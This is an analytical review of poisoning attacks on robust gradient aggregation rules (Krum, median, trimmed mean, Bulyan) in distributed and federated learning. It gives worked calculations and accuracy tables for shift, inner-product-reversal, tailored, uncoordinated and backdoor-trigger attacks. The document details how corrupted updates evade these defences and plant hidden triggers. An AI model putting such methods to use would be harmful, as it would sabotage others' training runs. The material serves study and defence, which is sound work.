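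Plain averaging dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift their values by 1σ, the average moves by 0.2σ. The robust rules discard honest values and keep corrupted ones, so the same attack moves their output further. The difference can be calculated by assuming that the noise is normal, independent and equally large for every honest worker.

Krum selects a corrupted gradient because the corrupted workers all send the same vector. The squared distance between two honest gradients is 2dσ², where d is the number of parameters. The squared distance from the corrupted vector to an honest gradient is (1 + z²)dσ², which is also 2dσ² when z = 1, but its distance to its own copies is zero. With 51 workers, 10 of them corrupted, Krum scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours, and selects the gradient with the lowest score. In units of dσ², an honest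 gradient scores 39 × 2 = 78. A corrupted one scores only 30 × 2 = 60, because 9 of its 39 neighbours are copies of itself. Krum therefore selects a corrupted gradient, and the full shift of 1σ enters the model update.

The trimmed mean in these experiments was the version used as Bulyan's final step, which averages the n − 2f values closest to the median. Ten corrupted values on the high side raise the median to about 0.3σ above the honest mean. The corrupted values are then only 0.7σ from the median, closer than many honest values on the low side, so the rule mostly cuts low honest values. On average, the output moves by a little over 0.4σ.

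Bulyan can concentrate the attack further because it first reduces the 51 vectors to 31. Up to ten of those can be corrupted, so the corrupted share can rise from a fifth to almost a third. Bulyan then averages only the 11 values nearest the median in each coordinate. If all ten corrupted vectors survive the first stage, the output moves by roughly 0.7σ.

| Rule | Estimated shift per step | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
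|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.4σ | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.7σ | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0σ | 20% |

The estimates rank the rules correctly and fit the earlier measurements, in which shifting every worker by 0.5σ left 28.4% and shifting every worker by 1σ left 20.9%. The attack therefore worked without controlling the median, because the corrupted values formed a tight cluster on one side and each rule kept them while dropping honest values. Control of the median matters when almost half the workers are corrupted, as in the paper's example.

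The same arithmetic fits the MNIST results less well. With 12 corrupted workers and a shift of 1.5σ, the trimmed mean and the plain average should both move by about a third of σ, yet the trimmed mean did worse. Under Krum, the corrupted vector should score 26 × 3.25 = 84.5 against 74 for an honest one, so Krum should have rejected any shift larger than about 1.36σ. Some property of the real noise must have helped the attacker. Baruch and colleagues don't derive a result for Krum either. They argue that small changes keep the distances small, and report that the values designed for the trimmed mean also evaded Krum in their experiments.

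An operator can't solve the problem by going back to plain averaging, because a single corrupted worker can fully control an average. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could use one corrupted worker to try to take over a plain average and the rest to apply the small shift.

### Hiding a backdoor in the noise

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor looks within the range of honest gradients for a set of values that makes the model respond to a trigger and otherwise behave normally. This attacker doesn't push every coordinate to the edge of that range.

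The corrupted workers start from the estimated honest average and train a copy of the model on examples with the trigger. They add a penalty for moving any parameter further than the spread among honest workers allows, and at the end they bring any values still outside that range back into it. All of them then send the result. In the main backdoor experiments, Baruch and colleagues kept the changes within 0.2σ, with 12 of 51 workers corrupted. The corrected formula permits 0.36σ, so these attacks stayed within the paper's limit, unlike the attacks on accuracy.

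In one version, the backdoor was meant to make the model misclassify a single training image. The model gave the attacker's chosen label more than 95% of the time, including in the rounds with the best overall accuracy. On MNIST, ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point under every aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.6% to 58.4% with plain averaging, 57.9% with the trimmed mean, 54.4% with Krum and 54.2% with Bulyan.

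In the other version, the trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner, meant to make the model classify any image containing it as class 0. The table shows the model's ordinary accuracy under each rule and how many images with the square it classified as class 0.

| Rule | Ordinary accuracy, MNIST | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Trigger works, MNIST | Trigger works, CIFAR-10 |
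|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Plain average | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

A model with no backdoor would put about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images in class 0 anyway, so the attack failed on that dataset with plain averaging. The robust rules again did worse than plain averaging. But plain averaging doesn't always stop the attack. In another MNIST run, the attacker allowed changes of up to 1σ and gave the backdoor more weight. The model trained with plain averaging then gave the attacker's chosen output every time the trigger was present, while still scoring 95.6% on ordinary digits.

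On MNIST, the loss of ordinary accuracy is too small for an operator to notice. On CIFAR-10, a loss of 4 to 8 percentage points would be visible in a comparison with a clean run, but Baruch and colleagues point out that someone training on a new task doesn't know what accuracy to expect. According to the conference abstract, the CIFAR-100 backdoors also reduce ordinary accuracy.

### The reviewers' objections

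In the public reviews of the NeurIPS paper by Baruch and colleagues, one reviewer played devil's advocate, summing up the paper's message as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work" and asking whether that was a tautology. The theorems behind Krum and Bulyan require the noise in honest workers' gradients to be small compared with the gradient. The attack needs large noise, so it doesn't contradict them. The summary of the reviews includes a request for a clearer threat model, because the attacked methods may still be robust in their original setting.

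That is correct as logic, but the guarantee is of little use to an operator because ordinary training almost never meets its condition. The paper led people to check this. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted, Krum's original condition requires the squared noise to be less than 1/551 of the squared gradient, and the condition that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use for the median requires less than 1/39. They measured the noise during 400 training runs under attack. Krum's condition never held in 394 of them, and in the other six, neither condition held for more than 4 of the 3,000 steps. The squared noise was often 10 to 100 times too large, and an operator could correct that only with batches 10 to 100 times bigger. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) had also compared the noise with the bounds at several batch sizes, and it warns that a rule whose bound fails is open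 to this attack.

The reviewer's point also applies less to newer guarantees, because the bounds on the robustness coefficient κ* don't assume that the noise is small. With 10 of 51 workers corrupted, they allow Krum an error of up to 2.8 times the honest noise. When Krum selects a vector shifted by 1σ in every coordinate, its error exactly equals the honest noise. The guarantee therefore holds throughout the CIFAR-10 attack, but it allows enough error for accuracy to fall to about 20%.

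Another reviewer called the experiments oversimplified, with three models on small datasets and one fixed arrangement of workers. This objection has held up better. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reproduced the result, but they also used small image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network was weak even without an attack, reaching only 59.6% accuracy. The small batches matter more. Each MNIST worker computed its gradient on 83 images, and the attacker's shift is z times σ, the noise in that gradient. With 100 times as many examples per worker, σ would be ten times smaller, and so would the shift for the same z. The paper's accuracy losses therefore can't be applied to a larger run without measuring that run's gradient noise.

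The same reviewer asked for a simple rule to predict when the attack would break a given defence. The formula for z is not a reliable rule, because it would have wrongly predicted that the shifts in the main experiments were too large.

The paper presents the attack as not needing an omniscient attacker, but a third reviewer couldn't tell whether the 12 corrupted workers in the experiments saw only their own data. The published algorithm takes only the corrupted workers' values as input, which suggests that they did. The reviewer also asked how many workers make up the "representative portion" that can estimate the honest spread. A dozen are enough by the error estimates above. A lone corrupted worker would have to process several batches per step to measure any spread.

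It is less clear who would carry out such an attack. The reviewer asked whether any practical distributed training relies on machines its operator doesn't trust. The attack assumes that all workers draw from the same data. This is normal when one organisation runs everything, but that organisation usually trusts its own machines. Federated learning has untrusted participants, but their data differ. The attack fits best where an intruder has taken over some of an operator's machines or the links between them. Baruch and colleagues called wrecking a model "not very interesting", but the reviewer pointed out that a company could gain by sabotaging a competitor's training run.

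Finally, the reviewers questioned the claim that the attack evades all existing defences. It evades those Baruch and colleagues tested, but they did not test DRACO, a 2018 method in which several workers compute the same gradients so that the server can compare them. The rules they tested all evaluate each step separately, whereas a filter that tracks what each worker sends over time can detect a bias that never changes direction. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) used such a filter and recovered full accuracy under this attack. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) reports strong resilience to the attack when workers send running averages of their gradients.

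## Why is it not enough to stay close to the true gradient?

An update can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduces an attack that exploits this, called inner product manipulation. Every corrupted worker sends the negative of the honest workers' average gradient, multiplied by a number ε that the attacker chooses to suit the aggregation rule.

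### Distance and direction

If the learning rate γ is small, g is the true gradient and F is the aggregation rule's output, a training step changes the loss by about

−γ · ⟨F, g⟩

The loss falls if the inner product of the true gradient and the aggregated update is positive, and rises if it is negative. A reversed update therefore undoes earlier training, which is worse than the slowdown caused by an update that is too short.

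Most guarantees limit only the distance between the rule's output F and the true gradient g. If that distance is at most r, the inner product of F and g is at least (‖g‖ − r) · ‖g‖, which is positive as long as g is longer than r. Suppose a rule in the one-parameter model is never off by more than 0.5. When the true gradient is 2, the output is between 1.5 and 2.5, so every step moves the parameter in the right direction. Once the gradient has shrunk to 0.3, the output can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8, and a negative output moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

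Xie and colleagues propose that a rule should count as robust only if ⟨g, E F⟩ ≥ 0 whatever the corrupted workers send. Blanchard and colleagues had already required a positive inner product in their definition of resilience, and Krum's noise condition is meant to guarantee it. The new definition is slightly weaker, because a rule that always outputs zero satisfies it. Yin and colleagues had noted in 2018 that such a rule resists every attack but learns nothing. Xie and colleagues don't dispute the earlier proofs. They add explicit recipes for attacks that keep the aggregate close to the true gradient while making its inner product with that gradient negative.

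### Reversing the median

In their example for the median, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two corrupted workers send −4 and −2. The sorted values are −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is −0.1. Its sign is opposite to that of the honest average, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

The server has used an honest value. The corrupted values only moved the median down to the lowest honest value, and any two values below −0.1 would have done the same. The squared error is 1.5 times the squared honest noise, so the median looks reasonably good when judged by the robustness coefficient.

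The first theorem generalises this example to n = 2f + 1 workers, where f is the most corrupted workers the median can tolerate. Suppose the honest gradients all have mean g and a standard deviation of at least σ in every coordinate. The attacker can make the inner product negative on average if every coordinate of g is smaller in size than

σ / √(n − f − 1)

In the proof, as in the example, the corrupted workers send values beyond all the honest ones in each coordinate, on the side opposite to the sign of g. If g is positive there, the f lowest values are all corrupted and the median is the smallest honest value. By a 1971 inequality, the smallest of k values is at least σ/√(k − 1) below their mean, and here k is n − f. With 25 workers and 12 corrupted, the proof therefore requires the noise in each coordinate to be more than √12, or about 3.5, times the gradient.

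If the noise is normal, the attacker needs much less noise than that. The smallest of 13 normal values is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the median changes sign when the noise is only 0.6 times the gradient. The theorem's condition is also stricter than necessary, because it requires a small gradient in every coordinate. The inner product is a sum over coordinates, so those where the attack succeeds can outweigh a few where it fails.

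However, the theorem as stated is wrong for very skewed noise, because the inequality applies to the spread of the values actually drawn, which can be much smaller than σ. Suppose 99% of honest values are 0.1σ below the mean and the other 1% are far above it. The median can't be more than about 0.1σ below the mean, because no honest value is. A gradient of 0.2σ would therefore keep its sign, although according to the theorem the attacker can reverse it.

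The trimmed mean does no better at this share, because it drops the 12 highest and 12 lowest of the 25 values, leaving only the median.

### Getting Krum to pick a reversed gradient

Krum discards distant vectors, so the attacker has to send a small one. In the second example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217, and three corrupted workers each send −0.1. With n = 9 and f = 3, each vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours.

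| Value | Squared distances to its four nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (three copies) | 0, 0, 0.0100, 0.0144 | 0.0244 |
| 0 | 0.0004, 0.0100, 0.0100, 0.0100 | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004, 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0144 | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0196, 0.0576 | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.0576 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.1296 | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.1296, 0.2304 | 0.4320 |

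Krum picks −0.1. Each corrupted value is identical to two others, so two of the four distances in its score are zero. Krum would also have picked the corrupted value if it had been anywhere between −0.22 and −0.04.

If the three had sent −4 instead, each would have scored about 32, and Krum would have picked the honest value 0.14. The median is 0.02 in both cases, because the same value stays in the middle.

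The second theorem covers n = 2f + 3 workers, where f is again the most the rule allows. Write v̄ for the honest average, and let every corrupted worker send −εv̄. Krum picks this vector if three conditions hold:

1. Every honest gradient is within a distance ‖v̄‖ of v̄.
2. Any two honest gradients are at least ε‖v̄‖ apart.
3. n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Each score covers f + 1 neighbours. For a corrupted gradient, f − 1 of these are copies of itself at distance zero, and the other two are honest. By the first condition, each honest neighbour is at most (2 + ε)‖v̄‖ away, so the corrupted score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖v̄‖². An honest gradient has no copies, and all its f + 1 neighbours are at least ε‖v̄‖ away, so its score is at least (f + 1)ε²‖v̄‖². Adding workers raises the lower bound on the honest score but not the upper bound on the corrupted one, and the third condition marks the point where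 the honest score becomes larger.

These conditions are hard to meet together. With 25 workers, 11 of them corrupted, the third condition requires ε to be above 1.38, but the first two can't both hold if ε is above 1.47, because 14 points that close to their average can't all be so far apart. In smaller runs, no ε meets all the conditions. A small ε requires a very large run, with more than 884 honest workers for ε = 0.1.

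The nine-value example doesn't meet the conditions either, yet Krum fails on it. Xie and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### Why earlier tests missed the problem

An attacker can send the median a reversed vector of any size, but making it larger has no effect once it is beyond every honest value. A small reversed vector also works when almost half the workers are corrupted, but it does less damage per step. Krum rejects large vectors, so the attacker has to stay near the honest gradients and send identical copies to lower their Krum scores.

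Earlier experiments had used the wrong kind of attack for each rule. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against an attacker who reversed the gradient and scaled it to a large length, which Krum handles well. Yin and colleagues tested the median on workers with false labels. An effective attack on the median puts all its values on one side of the honest ones, but Xie and colleagues think it very likely that these workers' values fell on both sides and partly cancelled out.

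### As training converges

Xie and colleagues argue that the conditions for reversing either rule become easier to meet as training succeeds, because the gradient shrinks while the noise usually remains.

In the one-parameter model with 25 workers, 12 of them corrupted, and 100 examples per worker, σ is 0.4. If the noise is normally distributed, the attack shifts the median by 1.67σ (0.67) against the gradient. At w = 5, the gradient is 2 and the median averages 1.33, so training continues at two-thirds of its usual speed. At w = 3.67, the gradient is 0.67 and the median averages zero. The model stops there, with a loss 0.22 above the minimum, because the attack would push it back if it moved closer to the best value of 3. With 100 times as many examples per worker, it would stop at 3.067, and the excess loss would be 0.0022.

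In this model, the attack stops training early but doesn't undo the progress already made. This is consistent with the original guarantees, which don't include reaching the optimum. For a neural network, Yin and colleagues prove only that training with the median passes through a point where the gradient has norm at most √2 · Δ, where Δ is proportional to the noise. If a rule's worst-case error is proportional to the noise, its output can't be guaranteed to have a positive inner product with the true gradient once that gradient is smaller than the error.

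The argument depends on the noise persisting. If a model fits every training example perfectly, the gradient on each example is zero, so the noise disappears along with the gradient.

Measurements from the start of a run may also understate the risk. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* compared noise with the rules' bounds only over the first 100 steps, when the gradient is often still large.

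### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xie and colleagues trained a small image classifier with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10. They used 25 workers, each with a batch of 50 images, and corrupted 12 workers in the tests of the median and 11 in the tests of Krum. They started the attack after training had made some progress, at the 100th pass through the data in one set of runs. They repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

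| Rule | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 and 0.1 | training fails |
| Median | 0 | training makes no progress |
| Median | −10 | training succeeds |
| Krum | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | training fails |
| Krum | 10 | training succeeds |

When ε is negative, the corrupted workers send a vector that points in the right direction, along the honest average. At ε = −10 this vector is ten times as long as the average, so the median's success there doesn't show that it can defend against an attack.

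At ε = 0, the corrupted workers send only zeros, and training stalls. With 12 zeros and 13 honest values in a coordinate, the median is exactly zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. If the gradient is half as large as the noise, and the noise is normal, they all have the same sign in fewer than 1% of coordinates. This explanation is simpler than Xie and colleagues' suggestion that the zeros make training noisier. Even without an attacker, 12 crashed machines would stall training if the server recorded zeros for workers that send nothing.

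Krum's results fit a rough calculation for a model with many parameters. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent and equally large for every honest worker. Krum should then pick the reversed vector at ε = 0.1 if one worker's noise is more than 0.33 times the gradient's length. The threshold is 0.45 for ε = 0.5, 0.61 for ε = 1, and about 7 for ε = 10, so noise between 0.61 and 7 times the gradient's length would produce the results in the table.

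The set of corrupted workers changed at random in every step. A real attacker would need access to all 25 machines to do that, but the changes don't affect the median or Krum, because neither uses a worker's identity or its earlier values.

Plain averaging does better than Krum against the small reversed vectors. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) shows that the average keeps its direction as long as ε is less than n/f − 1, which is 1.27 for 11 corrupted workers out of 25. At ε = 0.5, the average still points the right way but has only 34% of its proper length. At ε = 10, the average reverses, while Krum rejects the attack.

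The choice of optimiser could make a small reversed gradient more dangerous. Muon, an optimiser that has done well on language models, gives each weight matrix an update of a standard size, whatever the length of the input vector. If Krum selects a gradient reversed at a tenth of its length, Muon takes a full-size step backwards. However, *Byzantine-Robust Muon* reports that the Muon set-up it tested on CIFAR-10 kept higher accuracy under attack than ordinary gradient descent did.

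### Fewer corrupted workers

With 25 workers, the median tolerates at most 12 corrupted workers and Krum at most 11. Both theorems cover only these maximums, and the experiments tested no other numbers of corrupted workers.

The rules' guarantees do not cover the cases Xie and colleagues study, because their conditions fail there. With 11 of 25 workers corrupted, Krum's guarantee requires the noise to be less than 1/59 of the gradient. For the median, Yin and colleagues require the corrupted share plus further terms to stay below one half. With 12 of 25 corrupted, those terms must total less than 0.02, but the term that depends on the number of parameters is larger than that even for a model with one parameter. Xie and colleagues write that the attacks work "even when the assumptions and theorems presented in these papers are valid", which is true only in the sense that the theorems remain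 correct.

The table extends the same rough calculation to lower shares. It shows how large one worker's noise must be, as a multiple of the gradient's length, before the attacker can reverse each rule's output. The calculation assumes normally distributed noise and a gradient spread evenly over many parameters, which is the attacker's best case against the median. Against Krum, the attacker sends a vector just past zero.

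| Corrupted workers out of 25 | Noise needed against the median | Noise needed against Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | not allowed |
| 11 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 19 | 1.0 |

Having fewer corrupted workers makes the median much harder to reverse, but not Krum. When the noise is larger than the gradient, Krum can pick a single corrupted worker's vector even though no other worker sends a copy to lower its score. A vector near zero has almost no noise, so it is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another.

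A vector that only slightly reverses the gradient mostly stalls training. To drive training backwards at a useful speed, the attacker needs a larger ε and therefore more noise. When the noise equals the gradient, 11 corrupted workers can use an ε of up to 2.2, but five can use only up to 0.24. When the noise is twice the gradient, one corrupted worker can use an ε of up to 0.89, which reverses most of the gradient.

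*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) concludes from this attack and the one by Baruch and colleagues that a robust aggregation rule isn't enough on its own for provable robustness. For Krum, the calculation supports that conclusion even at shares of corrupted workers well below those Xie and colleagues tested. For the median with only a few corrupted workers, whether it does depends on how noisy the run is.

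## What does an attacker gain by tailoring the attack to the aggregation rule?

Baruch and colleagues set the size of their shift partly by formula and partly by trial, and Xie and colleagues chose ε by hand. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can instead run it privately to see what the server would output for each candidate vector, then keep the most harmful vector that the rule still lets through. This helps the attacker a lot against Krum but very little against the median.

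### Pushing every parameter the wrong way

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem that the attacker solves again at every step. Let w be the parameters the server would reach without an attack, and w′ the parameters it reaches with one. Let s be a list of +1s and −1s that records whether each parameter would have risen or fallen. The corrupted workers choose their vectors to maximise

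s · (w − w′)

This adds up how far the attack moves each parameter against its intended direction.

The direction matters more than the distance. In a test on MNIST with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, Fang and colleagues also tried an attack that maximised the distance between w and w′ regardless of direction. With the trimmed mean, this undirected attack gave an error rate of 10%, no worse than the 12% without an attack, while the directed attack raised it to 52%. With the median, the error rate was 12% under the undirected attack and 29% under the directed one. Only Krum failed against both, with error rates of 87% and 80% respectively.

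The best attack on both the trimmed mean and the median is the one Xie and colleagues used against the median. The corrupted workers send values just beyond all the honest ones, on the side opposite to the gradient's sign. The trimmed mean drops these values, but it also drops honest values at the other end, which shifts the result. If 20 of 100 workers are corrupted and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the attack moves the trimmed mean by about 0.42σ and the median by about 0.31σ.

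Krum requires a search:

1. The attacker takes a vector with the same size, λ, in every coordinate and the opposite sign to the update the server would have made.
2. It runs Krum as if every corrupted worker had sent this vector, starting from an upper limit on λ that the paper derives.
3. If Krum picks an honest gradient, the attacker halves λ and tries again.
4. Once Krum picks the corrupted vector, one worker sends it. The others send vectors a tiny distance away, so that the server doesn't receive exact duplicates.

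An attacker who sees only its own workers' data estimates the other workers' gradients from the honest gradients of its own, as Baruch and colleagues do. It uses the average of those honest gradients to guess the direction in which each parameter would move. Against the trimmed mean and the median, it then sets its values three to four standard deviations from the average, beyond almost all honest values. Against Krum, it runs the search using only its own workers' gradients.

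The table shows error rates for neural networks trained with 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted. CH-MNIST contains images of tissue from cancer patients. The workers had different data, each with more examples of one class than of the others.

| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, own workers' gradients | MNIST, all gradients | CH-MNIST, no attack | CH-MNIST, own workers' gradients | CH-MNIST, all gradients |
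|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% | 29% | 73% | 81% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% | 17% | 69% | 69% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 32% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

With the trimmed mean on MNIST, the less informed attacker guessed the right direction for 76% of parameters on average. Subtracting the 24% it pushed the wrong way leaves 52% of the full effect, which fits the measured rise in error of 8 percentage points instead of 17.

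Keeping the best model from any point in training helped in some cases. Against the less informed attacker, it cut the error on MNIST from 28% to 11% for the median, but only from 75% to 69% for Krum.

Attacks designed for one rule transferred poorly to others. On MNIST with logistic regression, the Krum attack raised Krum's error from 14% to 70%, but raised the trimmed mean's only from 12% to 15% and the median's from 13% to 18%. The trimmed-mean attack raised the trimmed mean's error to 25% and the median's to 20%, but had no effect on Krum. Krum rejects the trimmed-mean attack's vectors because they lie outside the range of the honest gradients in every coordinate, which puts them far from all the honest gradients.

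### Searching for the largest shift

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, simplified the problem by fixing the direction of the attack. Every corrupted worker sends

m = x̄ + γp

where x̄ is the honest average, p is the chosen direction and γ is the size of the shift. They tried three directions: the reverse of the honest average, the reverse of its signs alone, and the negative of each coordinate's standard deviation. The last is the direction Baruch and colleagues used. The attacker picks a direction by simulating a small training run on its own workers.

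Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also refine the search for γ. Halving stops at the first value the rule accepts, which may be little more than half the largest acceptable one, so they then increase γ in ever smaller steps until they find the limit. A value is acceptable for Krum if the rule picks the corrupted vector, and for MultiKrum and Bulyan if all the corrupted vectors survive the selection. For the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker looks for the γ that moves the output furthest.

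They also designed two attacks for an attacker who doesn't know the rule. Both rely on the fact that robust rules generally discard vectors far from the rest. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the honest gradients, the min-max attack uses the largest γ for which

maxᵢ ‖m − xᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

so the corrupted vector is no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other. The min-sum attack requires

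Σᵢ ‖m − xᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

The second condition lets m be as far from the honest average as the most distant honest gradient is, because the sum of squared distances from a vector to the honest gradients depends only on how far that vector is from their average. If the noise is independent and equally large in all d parameters, that distance is about σ√d, and min-max gives almost the same limit. In the standard-deviation direction, both attacks are then equivalent to Baruch and colleagues' attack with z = 1. Other attacks exploit the fact that the limit grows with d.

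Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say the min-max attack allows a much larger shift than the min-sum attack. This can happen if honest gradients differ mainly along a few shared directions, because the two most distant gradients then lie on opposite sides of the average.

The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fifty workers, 10 of them corrupted, trained AlexNet, an older image classifier. The attacker saw all the honest workers' gradients.

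| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | Tailored to the rule | Baruch and colleagues | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 43.6 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 36.8 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 12.3 | 45.6 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 40.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

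The tailored attacks did two to four times as much damage as those of Fang and colleagues. Against Krum, corrupting 5% of the workers was enough to reduce accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. The losses were smaller on MNIST, where the tailored attacks reduced accuracy by 11.0 points with the trimmed mean and 4.4 with the median.

Both attacks can push the trimmed mean's output as far as it will go in every coordinate, so the gain against this rule can't come from a larger shift. The attacks differ in direction. Fang and colleagues' attack pushes against the sign of the current gradient, which keeps changing wherever noise dominates, so successive pushes partly cancel out. The standard-deviation direction, which worked best on CIFAR-10 for every rule except Krum, pushes each parameter the same way at every step. *PoisonedFL* (2024) likewise criticises earlier attacks for coordinating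 only within a single step, and coordinates its own attack across many steps.

The comparison with Baruch and colleagues' attack is less fair. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr calculated z from the numbers of honest and corrupted workers. For 10 corrupted workers out of 50, the published formula gives 0.47 and the corrected one 0.25, but Baruch and colleagues used 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a larger shift.

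A shift that is too small can help the server. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, the attack by Baruch and colleagues raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points. The corrupted vector was close to the honest average, so it was probably less noisy than the single honest gradient Krum would otherwise have used.

### Corrupted workers that don't communicate

Most of these attacks assume that someone collects the corrupted workers' gradients and gives them a common plan. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes that assumption. Each corrupted worker has only its own data and the parameters the server sends to everyone. It calculates its honest update and adds a vector pointing the opposite way. It bases the length of that vector on how much the shared parameters changed over the last eight rounds. In each coordinate, it takes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from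 that median.

The workers follow the same training procedure, so their vectors point in broadly the same direction if their data are similar. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 20% of workers are corrupted. The coordinated attackers saw the gradients of all the corrupted workers but not those of the honest workers, except in *PoisonedFL*, where the attacker adds fake workers and sees only the shared parameters. Among the attacks in which the attacker didn't know the aggregation rule, PoisonedFL reduced accuracy the most in five of the nine rows.

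| Dataset and rule | XFED, no coordination | Best coordinated attack, rule unknown | Fang and colleagues, rule known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, median | 36.3 | 35.7 | 7.1 |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 43.4 | 43.0 | 21.1 |
| Purchase, MultiKrum | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| MNIST, median | 12.2 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 15.2 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| MNIST, MultiKrum | 12.5 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 26.1 | 38.2 | 34.6 |
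| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 51.2 | 50.9 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MultiKrum | 21.9 | 22.4 | 12.6 |

XFED did between 68% and 105% of the damage of the strongest coordinated attack in each row, so an attack can have most of the effect without communication. These figures don't isolate the benefit of coordination, though. A coordinated attacker could always run XFED on each worker, so the rows where XFED did more damage only show that the coordinated attacks tested were not the best available. Running the same attack with and without communication would be a cleaner test. Mouri and colleagues tested MultiKrum but not Krum, where coordination should help most because identical malicious updates lower each other's scores. Their Fashion-MNIST results are less reliable, because several are identical to two decimal places for two different networks.

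XFED did far more damage to four newer defences, which try to filter out suspicious workers and average the rest. On MNIST they lost 79 to 81 points, about as many as plain averaging lost. If a fifth of the workers are corrupted, each has to send about -4 times the honest average to cancel it. The corrupted vectors were therefore probably large, and the median and the trimmed mean limited the damage better than the filters did. FLTrust, in which the server compares each update with one it computes on a small trusted dataset, lost only 7 points.

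### Why did min-max fail in a more realistic federated test?

*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that the min-max and min-sum attacks did little damage even when the server used plain averaging. The server selected 10 of 100 workers in each round, and each selected worker made five passes over its own data before sending back the total change to the model.

Zheng and colleagues explain the result by rewriting the attack. If p is the reverse of the honest average, min-max and min-sum become inner product manipulation, with −λx̄ as the corrupted vector, where

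λ = γ/‖x̄‖ − 1

On Purchase, λ varied between −1 and 2. At λ = −1, the corrupted workers send the honest average. With 20% of workers corrupted, plain averaging keeps 40% of the honest update at λ = 2, and the update vanishes only at λ = n/f − 1, which is 4 here. When Zheng and colleagues set λ by hand, accuracy fell from 85% without an attack to 62% at λ = 3, 18% at λ = 4 and less than 1% at λ = 5.

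Local training keeps λ small. The permitted γ is roughly as long as the honest noise, so λ + 1 is roughly the ratio of the noise to the honest update. A worker with 500 examples in batches of 32 takes about 80 local steps per round. Over those steps, the part of the update that all workers share can grow 80-fold, while independent noise grows only about ninefold. The ratio could fall by a factor of up to nine, though probably by less because the worker reuses the same examples. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments, each worker instead sent the gradient of a single batch.

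The XFED experiments support this explanation. They also used Purchase, but with one local iteration per round, and min-max reduced accuracy under plain averaging by 35 points. The reduction was 38 points when the server selected 100 of 10,000 workers per round, so selecting workers doesn't remove the effect by itself. Selecting only a few can weaken it, because some rounds then include hardly any corrupted workers. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr selected 10 of 50 workers, the accuracy lost to min-max under the trimmed mean fell from 41.6 to 9.4 points.

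Plain averaging is also a poor test of an attack designed to get past filters, because it dilutes malicious vectors that a robust rule might keep. At λ = 3, Zheng and colleagues measured 62% accuracy with plain averaging but only 26% with MultiKrum. Their finding shows that long local training can make min-max harmless under plain averaging, but it doesn't apply to a data-parallel run in which workers send a gradient at every step.

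### What is each kind of knowledge worth?

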